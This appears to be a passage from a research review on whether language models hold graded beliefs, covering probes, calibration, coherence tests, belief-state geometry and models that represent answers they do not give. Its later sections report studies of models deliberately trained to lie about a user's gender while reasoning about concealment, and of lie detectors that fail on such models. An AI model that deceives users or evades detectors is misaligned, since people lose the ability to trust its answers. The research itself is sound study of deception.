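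Finally, the scale of a probe's score depends partly on the probe, not just the model. The toy probe described earlier gave a statement a score of 1.4, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.80. Multiplying the probe's weights and constant by three raises the score to 4.2 and the probability to 0.985, without changing the model or the ranking of the statements. When a probe separates its training statements perfectly, scaling up its weights always improves the fit, so the researchers' penalty on large weights largely determines the probability.

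None of the four numbers is automatically a degree of belief. To be one, a number would have to behave like a probability and meet the criteria for belief, such as affecting what the model does in many kinds of task.

### Calibration and coherence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the statements to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be true. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that calibration should become a primary target in evaluating and training language models. But as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly can be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 0.8, without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

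Coherence means that the numbers for related statements could all come from one probability distribution. Suppose a model gives these values for tomorrow's weather in Riga:

| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.70 |
| It will not rain | 0.40 |
| It will be windy | 0.60 |
| It will rain and be windy | 0.65 |

The first two should add up to 1, and they add up to 1.10. The last value should be no higher than either of its parts, so at most 0.60, and it is 0.65. (It also shouldn't be below 0.70 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.30. Anything from 0.30 to 0.60 would be fine.)

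Someone who treats such numbers as fair prices for bets will accept a certain loss. They will pay 0.70 euros for a ticket worth 1 euro if it rains, and 0.40 euros for one worth 1 euro if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 0.10 euros whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists exactly when the values are incoherent.

Checking statements two at a time can miss a contradiction. For example, a model might assign probability 0.5 to each of the statements A, B and C, and be certain that exactly one statement in each pair is true. Its beliefs about any one pair are coherent, but its beliefs about all three pairs cannot be true together, because at least two of the three statements must share a truth value. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own pairwise test,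 which allows for "neither" as well as "true" and "false".

### How language models do on the checks

*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, April 2025) concluded that the models of the time could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently. Later results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers get a probability from it.

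Li and colleagues used texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. Many of the texts paired a premise with a hypothesis that the premise made definitely true, made definitely false or left open. In each of 480 pairs of questions, they asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. Besides Qwen, they tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

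| Source of the number | Average distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" | 0.293 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |

The first two rows come from the same model and the same questions, but their errors go in opposite directions. If Qwen has a single degree of belief for each label, at least one of these methods measures it incorrectly. The researchers conclude that some of the incoherence comes from the method, not from the model's underlying judgement. They also turned off Qwen's written reasoning, which may have worsened its results.

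In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), GPT-5 passed the same kind of check almost perfectly on questions about which candidate would win which states in the 2020 US election. It sometimes rated a conjunction, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more likely than one of its parts. People in the original study sometimes rated a conjunction as more likely than both of its parts, but GPT-5 never did.

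A model can also look coherent because it is nearly always sure. Matta and colleagues gave a Qwen reasoning model questions with two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The confidence for the whole question should equal the confidence for the first step times the confidence for the second step given the first. The model's stated confidences differed from this product by only 0.060 on average, but mostly because they were nearly always close to 1, which made the product close to 1 as well.

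The researchers also measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed. By this measure, the model was more confident about the whole question than about its second step alone in 31% of cases, although the second step is easier. I would not read all of these cases as incoherent belief, because chance alone produces some reversals with only 16 answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that the apparent growth in coherence in larger models is at least partly a growth in unjustified certainty.

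*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports a harder test of fifteen models. Each model saw a share's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 ranges of the next day's return, one range per conversation. One especially incoherent set of answers gave 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of up to one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, which should have been 0.7833. The researchers scored each model by the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' accuracy differed little. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse.

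Bayes' rule also fixes how far a probability should move when new evidence arrives. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally break this rule when they answer directly, but that recent models do much better when they can reason in writing and run code. However, a program can calculate a correct probability on request without having held any degree of belief beforehand.

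### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict its other answers. This test is less demanding than coherence. People's stated probabilities are incoherent too, and we still predict what they do from what they believe.

In one study, nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case, the models were asked for 16 outputs, including a probability, a yes/no decision and several bets. Some of the decisions were equivalent. A model should make the same choice whether it is told to act when the probability exceeds one third, told to treat a missed case as twice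 as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one.

For the most capable models, the inferred number ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. Adding a second number per case did not detectably improve the results. These models' stated probability had more than 90% of the inferred number's predictive power, so stated confidence can be a good measurement of belief even if it isn't the belief itself. Weaker models were less predictable, and equivalent decisions had different thresholds. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was framed as a bet.

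Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was due to differences between the pieces of reasoning. A degree of belief may therefore be specific to one conversation rather than stored in the model's weights.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

All of this evidence comes from models' outputs. The best evidence for graded states inside a network comes from much simpler data, where researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe.

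Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from random processes with hidden states. Their simplest illustration produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again:

| Hidden state | Next symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | S1 |
| S1 | 1 | SR |
| SR | 0 or 1, equally likely | S0 |

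An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols has to work out the state. Before the first symbol, each state has a probability of 1/3. Then a 1 appears:

| State before | Probability | Chance of a 1 | Product | State now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | S1 |
| S1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | SR |
| SR | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | S0 |

The products add up to 1/2, the overall chance of seeing a 1. Dividing by it gives the new belief: 1/3 for S0, 0 for S1 and 2/3 for SR. In general,

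new probability of state j = Σ_i p_i T_ij / Σ_i Σ_k p_i T_ik,

where p_i is the old probability of state i, and T_ij is the chance that the process, starting in state i, produces the observed symbol and moves to state j.

If the next symbol is another 1, the observer can be certain that the state is S0. If it is a 0, the belief becomes 1/2 for S0 and 1/2 for S1. The following symbol is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the beginning, when the belief was 1/3 for each state. Both beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. If the next symbol is 0, an observer who held the 1/2 belief knows that a 1 must follow, while an observer who held the 1/3 belief gives a 1 a probability of only 2/3.

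Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for a probability of 1/3 for each state. For one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used in training, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The fractal is a specific prediction about a network trained only to guess the next symbol.

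To test it, they fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs:

b ≈ Wa + c.

Here a is an activation of 64 numbers, b is the ideal observer's three probabilities, and the fitting sets the weights W and the constants c. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which activation, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the fractal did not come from the map alone.

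Another process produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² of 0.31). The network therefore represented more than the probability of the next symbol. This representation appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

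They did not change the activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks used these beliefs. It also doesn't show how the networks updated them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied this updating and found that attention heads carry out a restricted form of Bayesian updating, in parallel rather than symbol by symbol.

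### Larger worlds and ordinary text

The first processes had three to five hidden states. A process resembling natural language would have far too many combinations of states for a network to give each its own probability. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five three-state processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens. A full distribution over all combinations varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks used about 10, with a separate set of directions for each process.

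Separate distributions need fewer dimensions, but they cannot represent how two uncertain things depend on each other, so the probability of a conjunction can only be the product of the probabilities of its parts. When the researchers linked the processes, the networks still learned separate distributions first, although this made their predictions worse, and added dimensions only gradually. If chatbots do something similar, it could contribute to their errors on conjunctions, but nobody has tested this.

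Two studies use conditions closer to those of real language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight states nudged its activations. A small transformer trained on this text partly tracked the variable. A linear map recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text with the same eight states but a different pattern of switching between them, reached 0.41. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the current state, and only a small part from learning how the states follow one another.

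In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B, long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. Its predictions came to match the curve, and its activations lay along a bent line, at positions that depended on the curve's average. Pushing an activation straight from an average of 300 towards 700 made the predictions too spread out at the halfway point, while moving it along the bent line kept the spread closer to the right value. The earlier work had no such intervention. However, the model's belief about the curve and its prediction for the next number are almost the same thing in this experiment, so it can't separate them the way the experiment with 36 beliefs did.

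### From the source of a text to a proposition

In these experiments, a hidden state is a fact about what generates the text, which for a chatbot could be the language, the topic or the kind of person writing. Suppose a model's input is a post from a flat-Earth forum. The model may assign a 95% probability to the writer being a member of the forum, and so predict "flat" after "The Earth is", but that probability is a degree of belief about the writer, not about the Earth.

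Predicting text can involve estimating how likely a proposition is. In a detective story, the murderer's identity is a hidden fact that shapes the later text, so assigning a probability to each suspect helps predict it. Weather reports similarly depend on the weather. It is therefore reasonable to expect language models to have graded states for some propositions, but none of these experiments tested for them. The Othello network doesn't provide that evidence either, because the list of moves completely determines the board, so an ideal observer is never uncertain about it.

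### Probability, fuzzy degrees or signal strength

In the small networks, probability clearly fits best, because the three numbers recovered for new sequences match the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Fuzzy degrees of truth would not be expected to follow that rule, since each hidden state either is the current one or is not. The numbers also add up to 1, but this is not evidence for probability, because a linear map fitted to targets that add up to 1 always produces numbers that do.

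The usual checks on a chatbot's answers are that a statement and its negation add up to 1 and that a conjunction never exceeds its parts. Fuzzy logic also meets both conditions, so a model could pass these checks and still be combining fuzzy degrees. The share-price test is more informative. Fuzzy logic's maximum rule for "or" would give the combined range 0.4000, but the model gave 0.8167. Łukasiewicz's rule for "or", which adds the two values up to a limit of 1, gets this case right but counts the overlap twice when two ranges overlap. GPT-OSS-120B's 14 answers were, on average, within about 0.002 of a probability distribution, which no rule of this kind would achieve. However, the model may have calculated its answers from the 60 returns in the prompt.

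The evidence so far supports only the claim that activations separating true statements from false ones carry a signal that tends to be higher for true statements. Even a perfect AUC can't show that a score has the scale of a probability. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study behaved as if they had such a signal, since their answers rose and fell together but had no fixed threshold.

Evidence of known strength could help distinguish a degree of belief from a signal that tracks how much the text has mentioned a claim. Suppose a prompt leaves it equally likely that a meeting is in Riga or in Tallinn, then quotes independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. One report of Riga should raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, and a second should raise it to 0.94. A probe's raw score corresponds to the logarithm of the odds, so each report should raise the score by the same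 amount. If a third source reports Tallinn, the score should fall by that amount, whereas a signal that tracks mentions of Riga would not change.

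## When a model represents an answer it does not give

Suppose a model answers "Yes" to every question of the form "Is this city in this country?", whether or not the city is there. Its answers then contain no information about where any city is. If a probe on its activations still ranked the true statements above the false ones, the model might represent propositions that it does not express. Researchers can test this claim with three conditions:

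1. The model's activations separate the cases in which a proposition is true from those in which it is false.
2. Its answers do not separate them, or do so much less well.
3. Simpler explanations, such as a probe that detects wording, do not account for the difference.

The second condition depends on what counts as the answer. A user sees only the word the model prints, but a developer can also read the probabilities the model assigned to each possible word. A proposition that the printed word doesn't express can still be easy to find in those probabilities. Studies that seem to disagree about how much models leave unexpressed have often compared their probes with different kinds of output.

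### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared probes with several outputs at once. They collect many possible answers to a question, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K is an AUC calculated separately for each question. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

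One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from the model Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing the answer | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
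| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranks all eight correctly, although it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5.

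The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it had not come up. The probe's average K exceeded the best external score's by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, or 40% on average. (These gaps are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would be 40%.) A smaller test on Qwen3-32B gave a gap of 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

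The design excludes some shortcuts. A probe can't succeed by detecting whether the subject is famous, because all the answers it ranks are about the same subject. It also can't have learned the facts in training, since the training and test questions had no names in common. And it doesn't seem to rank answers by how likely the model is to say them. Its correct training examples were the model's first-choice answers, so a probe that had learned likelihood would have placed near the bottom any answer that never came up.

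The size of the gap is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues call it a lower bound, because a better probe might find more. But a better external score would make the gap smaller, and they tested only three, although their definition compares the probe with every possible external score. The probe had also learned from labelled answers to the same four kinds of question, while the external scores had no such training.

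The probe also has limited practical value so far. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Picking a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for the point where a right answer gets lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), a list of premises and a possible conclusion. The model had to output YES or NO to indicate whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, which usually added or removed a negation.

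The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

Between the activations and the printed word come the scores that the model gives to each token. The YES–NO margin is

m = (score for YES) − (score for NO).

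If the model has to choose between these two words, it prints YES whenever the margin m is above 0. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the final activation, so m is too, and is in effect a probe that the model already contains.

The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, but the model always answered YES because every margin was positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 4.2 and 3.3, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.6 and 1.9. The model answers YES to all four, even though the valid conclusions have higher margins. If it answered YES only for margins above 2.93, all four answers would be right.

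Villuri and colleagues found an average threshold of 2.93 for the real data. The margins of valid and invalid conclusions overlap in these data, so no threshold could make every answer right, but moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. They chose each threshold using 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out. Answering YES to the half of the conclusions with the highest margins also gave 81%, so the correction doesn't depend on labelled examples.

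Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, accuracy rose to about 82%, and the order of the cases stayed largely the same. This suggests that the examples mostly shifted the margins rather than teaching the model any logic. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy to 90%, probably because it could then do more computation.

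### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the two AUC values to distinguish three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the probe | AUC of the margin | Does moving the threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Yes |
| Concealed | High | About 0.5 | No, because the information is only in the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | No, because there is nothing to recover |

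"Concealed" here implies no intention. It means only that the model computes the right verdict but the final weighted sum misses it.

When Qwen3-0.6B represents an answer it does not give, the problem is mainly miscalibration. The probe outperforms the margin by 0.076, which measures the information that the output probabilities don't reveal. This difference was only 0.010 in a 4-billion-parameter version of the model and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter version. On this task, anyone who can read the output probabilities could recover nearly everything the probe finds.

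Miscalibration cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' results in the same way, because moving a threshold doesn't change K. The larger gaps they found may reflect the difference between recalling an obscure fact and checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt. The gaps may also be partly due to the advantage their probe gained from training. A fair comparison would use the same models, and external scores with the same amount of training, on both tasks.

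A larger model does not always express more of what it represents than a smaller one. The 4-billion-parameter model was right 93.2% of the time when it could answer freely, and the 8-billion-parameter model was right 84.8% of the time. The larger model printed neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 answers. When it had to choose between the two words, its accuracy was 94.3%.

### What else the probe might detect

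An invalid conclusion may sound odd even to someone who has not read the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the prompt, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.82. Much of its AUC of 0.96 therefore comes from the conclusions alone.

Some of the invalid conclusions avoid this problem because they use the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, as in "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". For these, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. This is better evidence that the model represents whether a conclusion follows than the overall figure is, but there were only a few dozen such cases.

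The researchers then built a maze task in which the proposed answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at (0, 0) and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", which take it to (−3, 2). The model has to judge whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position is the correct end of some other path, so as groups, the right and wrong positions look the same. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUC of exactly 0.50.

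Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, and the diagnosis was "absent". For paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70. So the model seems to work out some of the short paths, and part of the result doesn't reach its output. The probe's near-failure on long paths also shows that the method doesn't find hidden answers everywhere. But "absent" means only that a linear probe found almost nothing, and a different kind of probe might find more.

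Claims about hidden answers are harder to support when models write free text. In another test, models wrote their own conclusions, and the researchers tried to predict which ones were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, a classifier using ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the probe on the model's activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be recognized from the text alone.

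How researchers label answers as correct can also create a false signal. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained enough of the right keywords, probes reached an AUC of 0.86 on new logical structures. The ten text features reached 0.87, because keyword labels depend on how the answer looks. Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend tasks with a fixed one-word answer, where the visible text can't reveal whether the answer is correct.

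### Answers in the wrong order

A bad threshold makes a model give the same answer too often, but it can't make the model favour false statements over true ones. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found base models that do. One of his tasks used 748 pairs of negated statements from Marks and Tegmark's set, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Bokaro is in India, so this one is true. The models had to answer "True" or "False", and Laubrock used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words as the score. The table converts his measure of sensitivity into AUC:

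| Model | Probe, base model | Answer score, base model | Answer score, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" almost every time, so their thresholds were bad too. But a bad threshold cannot explain an AUC of 0.27, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. None of Villuri and colleagues' three diagnoses covers such a reversal, although they found one. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, and moving the threshold did not help.

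The two Gemma base models are weaker examples because they gave less than a third of their total probability to the words "True" and "False". Two of the six base models had nothing to repair.

The perfect probe scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Laubrock trained these probes only on negated statements. In that set, a statement is true exactly when the city and the country do not belong together. A probe could therefore reach an AUC of 1 by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the sign, even if no activation combined that fact with the word "not".

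A second probe gives evidence for this worry. Laubrock trained it on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones (AUC of 0.16 and 0.18). After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, it usually ranked the true ones higher (0.98 and 0.69). The base models may have represented only that Bokaro and China don't go together, and leaned towards "False" for that reason.

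In that case, their activations did not represent whether the negated statement was true, though they contained enough information to work it out. Training a probe on plain and negated statements together, as Bürger and colleagues did to find their general truth direction, could show which of the two accounts is right.

### Where post-training repairs the answers

Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of another to locate the repair. Apertus and OLMo 2 both have 32 layers. When the first 8 came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, both hybrids answered as well as the fine-tuned models, but when the first 16 came from the base model, the improvement disappeared. The necessary changes are therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16, whereas correcting a bad threshold would have required changing only one number after the last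 layer.

He also copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at chosen positions in the prompt. The positions after the statement contain the instruction to answer in one word and the cue "Answer:". Copying the activations at these positions at layer 16 completely repaired both base models. In the two Gemma models, these positions also accounted for the whole repair from about the middle of the network onward.

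The models differed in earlier layers. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's words produced 82% of the improvement. Copying at those positions produced at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The OLMo 2 result was similar when the statement came before the question, so it did not depend on the model having read the question first. Post-training seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, while in Apertus it mainly changed how later positions use the statement.

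So "represented but misread" fits Apertus better than OLMo 2. Even for Apertus, the copied activations contain whatever information from the statement has reached the later positions by that layer. They show where the two versions differ, but not which step produced the difference.

Post-training can also make answers less accurate, as it did on average when Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but so did simple word counts. The models' answers were often close to chance or in the wrong order.

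The training data may explain the difference. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. He then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. Its answers became far better for news but worse than chance for short chat messages. A probe for AI-written news, fitted to the base model, also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order, and the fine-tuned model's answers largely matched the probe's ranking. Fine-tuning had connected the model's answers to information it already represented, even where that information was misleading.

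### Recognising that a problem has no solution

A model may also give an answer when it should say that there is none. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170 when asked how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must be the same. No plate meets both conditions on the letters.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, trained two probes on the activations of seven models working on such problems. The knowledge probe predicted whether a problem was unsolvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model's response treated it as unsolvable. The knowledge probe scored the licence-plate problem 0.72, on the "unsolvable" side, while the verbalization probe scored it −2.59, on the "solvable" side.

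Across the models, the knowledge probe had an AUC of 0.66–0.87 and the verbalization probe had an AUC of 0.83–0.94. The cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.26–0.65, and it would be 1 if they shared a single direction. The researchers conclude that models represent knowing and saying separately.

The cosines alone are weak evidence for this. Two noisy estimates of the same direction would also have a cosine below 1, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the least accurate knowledge probe, had the lowest cosine. The verbalization probe also had an advantage because it read activations from throughout the response, often after the model had written whether the problem was solvable.

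The effect of hints is more convincing. When the prompt included a hint that the problem was very probably unsolvable, the models' answers acknowledged this more often. Only the verbalization probe's prediction changed in 27–55% of cases, depending on the model, and only the knowledge probe's changed in 8–13%. The hint thus seems to have affected the models' answers more than their internal representations of whether the problem was solvable.

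Researchers also pushed the activations along these directions. This made two Qwen models more likely to say that an unsolvable problem had no solution. At high strengths, it also made the smaller one give up on most solvable problems, unless the researchers pushed only where the knowledge probe indicated "unsolvable". In Gemma and Llama, the push moved the activations as intended but didn't change how often the models declined to answer. Xiros and colleagues accept that the two directions may not cause the behaviour in those models. The experiments therefore provide causal evidence that knowing and saying are separate for Qwen, but not for the model that produced the licence-plate answer.

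### Failed readout and deliberate withholding

Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model withheld an answer on purpose. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) describes a state in language models similar to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The model fails to name a word from its definition, but picks the word out of a list and produces it after seeing its first letter. This is a failed readout, in which the model has the information but can't turn it into an answer when asked. In deliberate withholding, the model could give the answer but doesn't because of how it would affect the listener.

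Researchers have built models that come closer to withholding an answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to write replies that fit a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made a stronger version with models that reason in writing before they answer. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine "je suis allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then said it had no information.

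The translation is important evidence because the model's readout of the same fact works there. But Cooney and colleagues had trained the models on written reasoning too, so the reasoning might be a learned text rather than a record of how the model reached its answer. So they tested the models on new tasks where the user's gender was relevant but not asked about. One model used the trained gender in 60% of cases and a newer one in 78%. They suspect that many earlier models built to lie have no belief that contradicts what they say. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to represent it as green, or may just have learned which words to output.

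Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe three other reasons why a false answer may not be deliberate deception:

- **A reflex.** A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go and play in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, this suggests a reflex rather than an attempt to change what the owner believes.
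- **Role-play.** In one test, the prompt made the model a secret agent who had reason to lie to the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the agent's reply with stage directions about his posture and gaze, much as a novelist would. It may not have been trying to mislead anyone.
- **A changed belief.** When a prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it kept to this under most questioning. It may have accepted the claim, so its earlier answers in another conversation don't show that it was lying in this one.

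To show that a model is withholding an answer, researchers need evidence that it represents the true answer in the same conversation in which it denies knowing it, and that the denial depends on what the user believes. For example, a chatbot might recommend flights to Riga for a meeting but say it doesn't know where the meeting will take place. Researchers could add to the prompt that the user already has the address. A chatbot that was trying to keep the location from the user would no longer have a reason to deny knowing it, but one that denied it by reflex would probably still do so.

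A lie detector cannot yet replace these tests. On models that Cooney and colleagues prompted to lie, two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities had a balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. On models trained to lie, the detectors' balanced accuracy fell to 0.50–0.65. Another language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

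### A checklist of evidence

The first five steps below concern whether a model represents a proposition that it doesn't express, and the last four concern whether it withholds that proposition deliberately. Villuri and colleagues' logic task meets the first three, at least for the conclusions with swapped roles, but at step 4 a bad threshold explains most of the gap. They did not attempt step 5. Laubrock's experiments include causal interventions, but his work with probes for negated statements does not settle step 3. Cooney and colleagues' French translations are evidence for steps 6 and 7, though they come from separate prompts rather than one conversation.

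| Step | Evidence | Alternative that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answers fail in several wordings, and also when the model must choose one of the allowed words | The fault is in the format, as when the model prints neither YES nor NO |
| 2 | A simple probe works on new kinds of example and does much worse on random labels | The probe learned the task itself |
| 3 | The probe works when true and false cases match in wording and plausibility, with plain and negated statements mixed, and beats a classifier that sees only the text | The probe detects word associations or visible features of the text |
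| 4 | The probe ranks the cases better than the output probabilities do | The answer is already in the output, behind a bad threshold |
| 5 | Changing the activation changes the answer, or the result of a related task, as predicted | The information is present but the model doesn't use it |
| 6 | The model relies on the proposition in another task within the conversation in which it denies it | The prompt changed what the model represents as true |
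| 7 | The model can state the proposition when it has a reason to, without new information about it | The readout fails |
| 8 | The denial continues after the user ends any role-play | The model is playing a part |
| 9 | The denial changes with what the listener already knows or is likely to do | The denial is a trained reflex |

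## Reading unspoken propositions without knowing them in advance

An ordinary probe can only test a proposition that someone has already chosen, so it can't find those that researchers didn't think to ask about, such as that the user is lying or that the conversation is a test. Three newer methods instead start from the chatbot's activations and produce words or statements. With each of them, some of the content may come from the method itself.

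### Thought logging

Chalmers calls the long-term goal thought logging. A thought log is a running list of the propositions that a system represents, with its attitude to each. His sample log, for a system playing chess, comes down to this:

| Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win the game |
| Judgement, with a degree of belief of 0.8 | If I move the queen to f8, I will win |
| Goal | I move the queen to f8 |
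| Action | I move the queen to f8 |

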